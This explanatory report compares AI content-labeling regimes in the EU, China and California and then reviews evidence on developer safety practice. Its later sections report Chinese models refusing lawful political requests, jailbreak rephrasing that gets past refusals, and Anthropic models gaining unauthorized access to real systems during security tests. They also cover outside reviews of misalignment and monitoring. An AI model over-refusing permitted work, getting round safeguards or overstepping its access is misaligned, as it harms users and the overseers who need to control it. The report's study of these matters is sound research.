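The Code helps an engineer decide what to test, but not whether the result is good enough. It calls for "low error rates" without giving a figure, and providers use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. Chinese providers also write their own safety questions, but GB/T 45654 at least sets the pass mark.

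Signatories must normally mark images, audio, video and document files twice. The first mark is digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content, with a time stamp where possible. IPTC concludes that only C2PA's specification fits this description. The second mark is an invisible watermark, as a backup in case the metadata is lost.

An answer in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Texts shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) don't need one, because current methods can't mark them reliably.

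Providers may also store fingerprints of their output, or log the output itself (usually text), and compare suspicious content with these records. Neither method is sufficient alone, and the Code includes privacy safeguards for both.

When a user asks an AI service to edit a marked picture, the provider must make its best effort to keep the existing metadata. Providers must also prohibit the deliberate removal of marks in their terms of use, and they may not offer tools for circumventing the marks. Signatories that run social networks or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata on those services.

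A provider must offer a free way to check whether its own system generated a piece of content. This can be a public specification, a program or an online service. If the service is expensive to run, providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and authorities never have to pay. The provider must delete uploaded content right after the check.

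Detectors that look for traces of AI in unmarked content remain optional. Bontcheva and colleagues didn't consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements, which fits the detectors' poor results on pictures that have circulated online.

**Finding the right detector.** Because each watermark normally needs its own detector, checking a picture without metadata for all of them takes time. It also produces more false alarms. If 50 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

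1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or 39%

By 2 February 2027, signatories must have at least one solution to this problem. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, mark the content with a public "signpost" that identifies the detector, or join a shared detection service. The Code also permits any other solution that works comparably well.

Deployers can use the Code's free EU icon, which contains the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. Neither has a minimum size, but people must be able to notice and read the one used. A deepfake recording normally needs a short spoken notice at the beginning, while the Chinese standard also allows one at the end.

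### The case for leaving methods open

Bontcheva and colleagues give two reasons for not requiring a single technique. In most cases, no technique has all four qualities, especially for content that people can spread online, and the technology is changing quickly. A signatory may therefore replace the two layers with another method, or even one mark, if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

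This argument is stronger for watermarks than for metadata. If the EU had chosen one watermark, it might have locked companies into a method that someone later learned to remove. A usable metadata standard already exists, and if IPTC is right, the Code in effect requires it. The drawback of not choosing a watermark is that providers can build incompatible ones. China avoided this problem by relying on metadata.

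### What a signature is worth

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. ByteDance, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI aren't on the list, though they may still comply with Article 50 in other ways.

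The total is also a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many small agencies, and one large image service may produce more pictures than all of them combined.

The European Commission promises signatories "legal certainty", but following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its text. The European Parliament and Council likewise state in the 2026 amendment that such codes give no presumption of conformity. In practice, signatories benefit because authorities will focus on whether they follow the Code. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and authorities in different countries may judge those methods differently.

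The amendment also removed the Commission's power under Article 50 to give the Code legal force by approving it through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision.

### Harmonised standards

EU product law usually gives companies more certainty through harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, and experts from companies, research institutes and other organizations draft it. After the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may use other methods but must then prove that these comply.

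JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for AI standards. Its work for the AI Act has mainly concerned "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Delays in the standards for these systems were one reason the EU postponed the rules for them to December 2027 and August 2028.

No harmonised standard covered marking when the Code appeared in June 2026. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that interoperability standards still had to be developed, except for signed metadata. Schmitt and colleagues found that existing international AI standards covered subjects such as company management and bias, but not how to design, embed or verify a label.

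A future marking standard might also carry less weight than usual. In its 2024 wording, Article 40 of the AI Act grants the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems and general-purpose models but doesn't mention Article 50. A marking standard might therefore serve only as evidence of the state of the art, which providers must already take into account.

### An audit of four platforms

Under Article 50, social networks have no general duty to look for marks or label their users' posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. It doesn't specify what the labels should look like or how platforms should detect unlabeled content.

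*Drowning in AI Slop*, from September 2026, tested what platforms do in practice. At the end of August, researchers from Maastricht and St. Gallen searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for 15 keywords related to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI. After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 images and videos. They drew a random sample of 500, balanced across platforms and keyword types, and checked each post by eye against the legal definition of a deepfake.

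The 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate for similar posts could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views and included fabricated war footage and fake videos of politicians.

In a separate test, the researchers made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to the platforms. The table also shows how many of the 10,722 posts had labels.

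| Platform | Test uploads labeled | All collected posts with labels | Posts from risk searches with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 34% | 19% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 21% | 11% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 5% | 1% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 12% | 5% |

The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. This was better than in Indicator's earlier test, in which Instagram labeled only 14% of uploads, but the two tests used different tools. The last two columns don't measure how well the platforms label AI content, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-generated.

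The researchers also downloaded many of the uploaded files. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find. Google's tool looks for its SynthID watermark, so the result supports the Code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata. It also shows why only encouraging platforms to preserve metadata may not be enough.

The audit didn't test legal compliance. It took place before the December deadline for older systems, and of the ten tools' providers, only Google, Meta and OpenAI were on the Code's November list. The researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes, since they counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers had classified as genuine or unclear.

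Platforms can also remove a deepfake instead of labeling it. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) counted 153 million reports of action on "synthetic media" in an EU database of moderation decisions. About 130 million were removals, and only 1.4 million concerned labels. But platforms choose how to fill in these reports, and the content may have broken other rules, so the figures don't show how often platforms label AI content.

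### Marking the same image in the EU and China

For the machine-readable mark on G's picture of the burning factory, the two systems compare as follows:

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the method | The provider; signatories follow the Code | The CAC, through GB 45438 |
| What the file needs | Under the Code, signed metadata and a watermark | A metadata label; signature and watermark optional |
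| How exact the rule is | Four qualities, with no maximum error rate | Exact field names and values |
| What happens on failure | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Usually a correction order or warning; a service may go offline |

The figure for the EU's maximum fine comes from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. The Chinese Labeling Measures, by contrast, set no fines of their own.

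A Chinese inspector can open G's file and see within a minute whether the label is there and has the right fields. If the label is correct when the picture leaves G's service, G has met its obligation, even if the first website to receive the picture deletes the label. In the EU, G may have to show that its mark can survive such treatment. If it doesn't, the authority still has to decide whether a better mark was technically feasible at a reasonable cost, and G can dispute that.

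## The United States and international bodies: voluntary standards and state law

Companies that follow the EU's code will mostly sign their metadata in the C2PA format. C2PA is a voluntary coalition that is part of the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit. The United States has no federal counterpart to China's labeling rules, but California now requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, video and audio.

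### How C2PA builds a Content Credential

A Content Credential consists of one or more signed records called manifests. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes how a manifest's parts fit together. For company G's picture of the burning factory, the process works roughly like this:

1. G's software writes several assertions, which are statements about the file. One records that an AI model created the picture, and another contains a hash of the picture's data.
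2. The software calculates a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a "claim".
3. It signs the claim with G's private key.
4. It attaches G's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to G. It can also add a time stamp from an outside service.
5. It packs everything into a manifest and stores the manifest in the file.

If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the claim, the signature fails.

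**Edit history.** Suppose a user opens the picture in a photo editor that supports C2PA and has AI add a fire engine. The editor creates a second manifest recording that it opened and edited the picture, and keeps G's manifest as an "ingredient". According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), the editor can also mark that edit as AI-assisted and specify which part of the picture it changed. The record for a photo in which AI replaced only the sky can therefore be more accurate than the "1" in the Chinese label.

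A program that verifies the edited picture starts with the newest manifest and follows the order set out by C2PA. It checks the signature, the time stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate, then the assertions, the earlier manifests and finally the picture itself. The last check catches anyone who copies G's credential into a genuine photograph, because the photograph's hash won't match. The example of a protected label in the Chinese standard doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

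A forger could also sign a false record with their own key. The signature would be mathematically correct, so the program verifying it must confirm that the signer's chain of certificates leads to an authority on its trusted list.

The signer is normally the company that made the software or camera, not the person who used it. Creator Assertions' draft specification *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an optional statement that lets a person prove their identity and record their role in making the content.

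Even a trusted signer can't guarantee that the event in a picture happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, describes a case in China in which the authorities detained someone for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the video had an AI label.

### The Chinese label and a Content Credential on the same picture

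| | Chinese "AIGC" label | Content Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who is identified | The generation provider and the latest platform | The signer of each manifest, usually a software or device maker |
| Who can verify it | Anyone can read it, but outsiders can't confirm it unless the provider added a signature they can check | Anyone with a checking program that trusts the signer |
| What survives an edit | The original label, if the editor keeps metadata; no record of the edit | The old manifest and a new one, if the editor supports C2PA |
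| What it reveals about the user | A content number that the provider may be able to link to an account | No name by default, but possibly prompts, reference images and editing steps |

C2PA's longer record helps investigators, but it can also expose more about honest users. For example, a designer might not want a client to see the prompts used to make a picture.

If the editing software doesn't support C2PA, it may delete the manifest or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's remedy, durable Content Credentials. A watermark or content fingerprint lets a program find a copy of the credential stored elsewhere. This works only if somebody keeps the copy available.

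A file should be able to carry both the Chinese label and a C2PA manifest. In a JPEG, the Chinese label can go in the APP1 segment, while C2PA uses APP11. GB 45438 allows only one implicit label per file, but a C2PA manifest isn't a second "AIGC" label.

When the picture reaches a Chinese platform, the platform has to replace two values in the label. C2PA's hash normally covers that part of the file, so this lawful change would break G's credential. The platform could fix this by signing a new manifest that records the change, but Chinese rules don't require it to. G could instead leave the label out of the hash, but then the C2PA signature wouldn't protect the label.

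### Voluntary use by generators and platforms

C2PA reported in July 2026 that more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates supported its standard, but many of these organizations may not add credentials to any content.

In early 2025, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately.

Some of the largest services now use more than one mark. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 combines C2PA credentials with SynthID, Google's watermark. Google also uses SynthID in its Nano Banana image models, and the SynthID detector helped expose a fake photograph of a senator in hospital.

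The review's comparison of models doesn't mention either mark for xAI's Grok Imagine, Alibaba's Qwen-Image or ByteDance's Seedream. The comparison mainly covers what the models can do, so the omission is weak evidence that they lack marks. Alibaba's and ByteDance's public services in China must add the Chinese label in any case.

Marking requirements are harder to apply to models that people can download. Someone who runs Alibaba's downloadable Qwen-Image 2.1 on their own computer is outside the controls of Alibaba's hosted service and may be able to switch off or remove the marking step.

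*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) covers the published policies of 40 popular social media sites, collected between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds of the sites explicitly described how they handled AI-generated content, and labeling was one of the most common measures. The others relied on their general content rules. These published policies don't show how many platforms read a Content Credential or display its contents.

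The August 2026 audit of four platforms suggests that, at least for popular tools, platforms are now a bigger problem for labeling than generators, because they failed to label many files that carried machine-readable signals. The ten tools in that test don't represent all generators, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the whole market in 2026.

### Federal guidance and its limits

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published the main federal document on marking AI content, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), in November 2024. President Biden had ordered the work in an October 2023 executive order.

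The report reviewed metadata, watermarks and detectors, along with ways to keep models from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. It found no single technique that would solve the problem, and it set no requirements for companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the report remains available as a technical reference.

Since then, Congress has acted against one harmful use of AI instead of requiring marks on AI-generated content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and labeling them as AI-generated is no defense. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested that NIST turn its work on evaluating deepfake detectors into a guideline for forensic evidence.

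*New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described federal transparency efforts in August 2026 as still "in early stages".

### What California requires now

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and the first duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment, SB 1000, changed those duties when it became law on 30 September, effective immediately, so summaries from August are out of date.

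Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the changes. The most important is that the act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use, rather than only providers with more than a million monthly users or visitors. A student who puts an image generator on a public website could have the same marking duty as OpenAI.

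The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) has published, requires a "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio, to the extent technically feasible. Text is exempt. The disclosure is similar to China's implicit label and has to convey, directly or through a permanent web link:

- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
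- whether the system created or altered the content

The Chinese label includes the provider and an identifier, but no time stamp or separate version field. G would have to add this information to serve users in California. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the color don't trigger the duty.

The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with widely recognized industry standards. C2PA is an obvious candidate for such a standard, although the act doesn't name it. But C2PA metadata alone would probably be too easy to remove, because many ordinary programs delete it. A watermark that links to a permanent web page might meet both requirements, since the page could hold the details that don't fit in the watermark.

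Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own system created or altered a file. They can send users to another company's tool if it meets the same conditions, which should help small developers.

California's original act required providers to give users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 removed that duty; according to its findings, conflicting visible and hidden information would damage trust. China requires both visible and hidden labels for most public services. In California, people will mostly depend on platforms to show them what the hidden mark contains.

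The duty on platforms starts on 1 January 2027 under another amendment, AB 2713. According to the text on CalMatters, it covers social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. They must detect provenance data, tell users when the data identify a file as AI-generated, and let users inspect the details. Where technically feasible, they may not "knowingly strip" the data.

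Unlike Article 6 of the Chinese Measures, the amendment has no provision for files without metadata. A platform only has to act on data that follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. The act doesn't define "widely adopted" or "established", so it is unclear whether an American platform would have to read a label in the GB 45438 format.

| Date | Who | What changes |
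|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | First marking and detection duties |
| 30 September 2026 | All providers of publicly accessible systems | Revised duties under SB 1000 |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms | Must detect, show and preserve provenance data |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | May not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosure |
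| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Must let users include provenance data, by default |
| 1 January 2029 | Systems that mainly assist disabled people | Their exemption ends |

A provider that learns that an identifiable licensee has modified a model to disable the marks has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If it doesn't, the provider must inform the state's attorney general. But providers don't have to look for such changes, and an anonymous person who downloads a model is unlikely to receive a notice.

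**Penalties.** Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts separately. A provider that ignored one duty for a whole year would owe

365 × $5,000 = $1,825,000

This is a serious amount for a small company but trivial for a large developer. The total could be much higher if a court counted every unmarked picture as a separate violation, and the text is unclear on that point.

The act has also had some influence abroad. In the California State Senate's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (the actual date was August 2), the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules credit the act with an "instrumental role" in their work. The press release celebrates the law, so their praise is probably generous, but both texts do call for marks that are hard to remove and a free way to check them.

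### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, publish voluntary standards that companies in any country can use. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers a company's "AI management system", the policies and procedures it uses to control its AI work.

ISO doesn't issue certificates. An outside auditor checks whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, chosen controls, kept records and corrected problems. The certificate applies to the part of the organization that the auditor examined and doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

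Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, GB/T 45654 includes a product test, with a question bank and a 90% pass mark for the model's answers. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while one of its models gave bad answers to a fifth of the Chinese test questions, provided that it had followed its procedures and was dealing with the problem.

Conversely, a small team could train a model that passes the Chinese test but have no plan for what to do if the next version fails. A certificate is better evidence of whether a team has such a plan. It is weak evidence of how a chatbot will answer, and customers can easily mistake it for a safety rating.

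### China's guidance on generative AI risks at ISO

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 on general subjects such as data governance and security and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. Jiemian News reports that nearly 400 Chinese experts have registered with the relevant ISO bodies.

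The figure of 78 standards is hard to interpret without a list of them. Leading a standard's development can mean supplying the project leader while experts from many countries write and vote on the text. The total also doesn't show how many of the standards are finished or how many companies use them.

The regulator also said that guidance on risks such as deepfakes and model "poisoning" was the world's first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. This guidance is almost certainly ISO/IEC TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, because its title matches the one in Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

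The project began about two years before the announcement. An international vote on the proposal opened in October 2024. The proposal form, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), named Qing An of Alibaba as the proposed project leader and gave January 2027 as the target publication date.

By 8 May 2026 the document had only reached ISO's stage 30.20, when national members begin to study a committee draft. That leaves little time to meet the target. "TS" stands for technical specification, which is less formal than a full international standard, and this one contains guidance.

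The proposal argues that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks controls for the particular risks of generative AI and that no standard defines who should deal with them. In an example from the 2024 ISO outline, a model's developer may not be able to manage malicious users, so the platform or service that deals with those users has to share the responsibility. Sharing responsibility this way makes practical sense, but it could also help model developers resist liability for misuse.

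The outline lists eight objectives, from privacy and fairness to preventing "catastrophic threat". It covers models that behave differently when people are watching, and systems that make it easier to write malware or learn about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The final version of GB/T 45654 does not require tests for any of these dangers, even though Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

Other passages resemble Chinese domestic rules. Content likely to cause confusion should be "marked and traceable", much as in the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and output should agree with "mainstream social values". The outline doesn't specify whose values those are, which could be a problem for a document meant for every country. The ISO committee may have changed or removed that wording since 2024.

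## How each approach has changed developers' safety practice

A document about a risk, such as the ISO proposal, is weak evidence of how a developer handles that risk. To attribute a change in practice to a standard, we also need some idea of what the developer did before, or what similar companies do without the standard. Such evidence is scarce in China, the EU and the United States.

### What registration does to a Chinese model

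The best-documented effect in China comes from registration. Bit Wise's sources described companies adjusting new models until officials accept them, so government testing changes how some models behave before launch. Whether GB/T 45654 caused these changes is less clear, because officials test models with their own questions and the Interim Measures had already prohibited the same content.

The Chinese rules' effect on training data is harder to show. In its 2024 paper on the V2 model, DeepSeek reported that it had filtered out contentious material, such as text reflecting values influenced by regional cultures, and that the model did slightly worse on some questions about American values. The rules encourage this kind of filtering, but DeepSeek explained it as a way to avoid bias. Developers in other countries also filter out pornography and violent material, so the rules may only lead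 a Chinese company to count and record what it would have removed anyway.

The standard more plausibly explains why companies work to set numbers, since few would independently decide to have people check 4,000 items of each type of data or to write at least 50 test questions on separatism. But the CAC doesn't publish companies' applications, so outsiders can't see how carefully companies do this work or whether it changes the model.

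### The same petition in Beijing and Washington

Outsiders can at least test the finished models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version might concern Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and the third two invented cities. The table shows how often four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones refused these requests when asked in English.

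| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when asked about Chinese cities.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to help organize people, compared with 33% of requests to help express an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government. These refusals go well beyond the risks listed in GB/T 45654, which include subversion and separatism but not peaceful campaigns in the government's favor.

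The models also refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without trying to organize anyone. Failure to recognize the difference doesn't explain these refusals, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify such requests, the three that always answered recognized 95% of them as not mobilizing anyone.

Companies may be more cautious because they fear the regulator, since one forbidden answer may harm a company more than many unnecessary refusals. The standard's bank of questions that a model should answer may do little to limit such refusals, because companies can choose easy questions. Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused the refusals. They also consider other possible causes, including training data and safety training that makes a model more likely to refuse anything sensitive. American models also refused more often when a request concerned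 China, so Chinese rules can't be the whole explanation.

The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only explicit refusals would miss much of this evasion.

### Political refusals and dangerous requests

A model that refuses to discuss political topics may still answer dangerous requests, such as how to build a weapon. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests.

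That could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them produce a difference at least this large:

17 / 70 ≈ 0.24

The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. So this comparison doesn't show that Chinese models are stricter about politics than about other harms, though the experiment with the cities does show that they treat China as a special case.

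*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models assist with influence campaigns, provides clearer evidence that censorship can look like safety. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate fell by 64 percentage points, and its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts with a filter outside the model. Someone who saw only the low compliance rates might think these models were good at recognizing harmful campaigns.

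Researchers can also change how a model refuses political questions without much affecting how it refuses harmful requests. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found a pattern in a Qwen model's internal activity that distinguishes refusing from answering, then adjusted it for political questions. Political refusals fell, but the model kept a 99% safety score on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. This suggests that a developer could relax political censorship without making a model more likely to help criminals.

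A high refusal rate is also poor evidence of resistance to determined users. Liu and colleagues used a program to rephrase political requests that the models had refused, making up to 64 attempts at each. In preliminary results, the rephrasing got answers to 74.5% of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. Claude and Gemini were much more resistant.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar weakness on non-political topics. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. Newer models may do better, but a model with this weakness could still pass the tests in GB/T 45654, which don't have to include disguised requests.

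### Severe risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 and the emergency response center CNCERT deal with severe risks in a separate, non-binding guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. They released the revised version on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as a "toolbox".

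The framework pairs risks with countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain the most important ones:

- **Weapons.** Extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. Developers should keep sensitive information on these subjects out of training data.
- **Loss of control.** People should keep the final say at critical stages. Systems should have "circuit breakers" and a one-click control for extreme situations.
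- **Open models.** Criminals could build malicious models from ones that anyone can download. Developers should examine more closely how flaws spread from one model to others.

Sheehan and Singer consider the last countermeasure unsatisfying. The other two also leave engineers much to decide, such as which chemistry papers are sensitive and what should trip a circuit breaker.

The language is still stronger than in earlier Chinese guidance. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sees a shift from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote this in a commentary on the CAC's website, which suggests the regulator is at least willing to publicize the idea.

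It is unclear whether any testable standard for weapons misuse or loss of control has followed the revised framework. GB/T 45654 came out about five months before the framework and doesn't require tests for either risk. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework bases the grade on a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. A hospital or power company could use the grade to identify which systems need more care, but someone would still have to test whether the safeguards work.

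Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards faster than the United States would. This has some precedent. TC260 drafted a plan for further standards four months after the first framework, and the labeling standards on that plan were in force within a year. But labels are much easier to specify than a test of whether a model will resist being shut down.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

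The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025, alongside a separate voluntary code of practice (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The code's Safety and Security chapter is for models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

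By law, developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The chapter describes a way to do this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the EU's AI Office.
2. It assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
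3. It defines risk levels, mainly by what the model can do, and decides which risks are acceptable.
4. It tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators.
5. It adds safeguards and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model.
6. It monitors the model afterwards and reports serious incidents.

The chapter sets no pass mark comparable to the 90% in GB/T 45654. A developer chooses its own risk levels and has to justify them.

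The documented effects are mostly changes to written policies. Some company frameworks now use the chapter's four risk categories, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) added references to EU guidance in its December edition. Several large developers had published frameworks before the code existed, so the EU didn't create the practice, but it may have made it harder to abandon. Developers now also have to explain their decisions to an authority. The AI Act scheduled the Commission's power to enforce these duties to begin in August 2026, which leaves little time to see whether developers test or delay models because of it.

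### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the 12 was from mainland China, although Zhipu had made the promise in Seoul. A Chinese company may test for severe risks without publishing a policy.

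Most frameworks start from dangerous capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for example, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If a test shows that a model is approaching such a level, the company has to consider what protection the model needs.

These frameworks are company policy, even when they look like standards. The documents compare as follows:

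| Document | Kind | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654 | Recommended national standard | The standard |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Government-backed guidance | No testable limits |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Voluntary code supporting a law | The developer, with the AI Office checking |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary management standard | The company, with an auditor checking its procedures |
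| Google's or Anthropic's framework | Company policy | The company |

A company can rewrite its own policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one such change, in the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objects that Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility and had made other costly decisions for safety, including strong safeguards against biological weapons.

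Calvin also criticized Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Anthropic wrote it for SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Because the law makes a company's promises enforceable, it also gives lawyers a reason to promise less. SB 53 may therefore have changed companies' published frameworks more than their engineering practice.

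Accidents can change practice quickly without a new standard. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to security and training. The company attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to models willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

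### What outside reviewers found

A framework is more credible if an outsider checks how the company applies it. The most detailed public reviews are by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These reviews began as practice for Anthropic's own policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which METR also reviewed, concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not negligible.

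In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. It published the assessment as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and vague answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including its own tests, led METR to agree that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

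The October 2026 review covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers don't want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Details missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

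Jurkovic and colleagues based this review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next project. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't fully check that judgment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

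Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. The changes may have been sensible, but a company that sets its own thresholds can change them as its models get close to reaching them.

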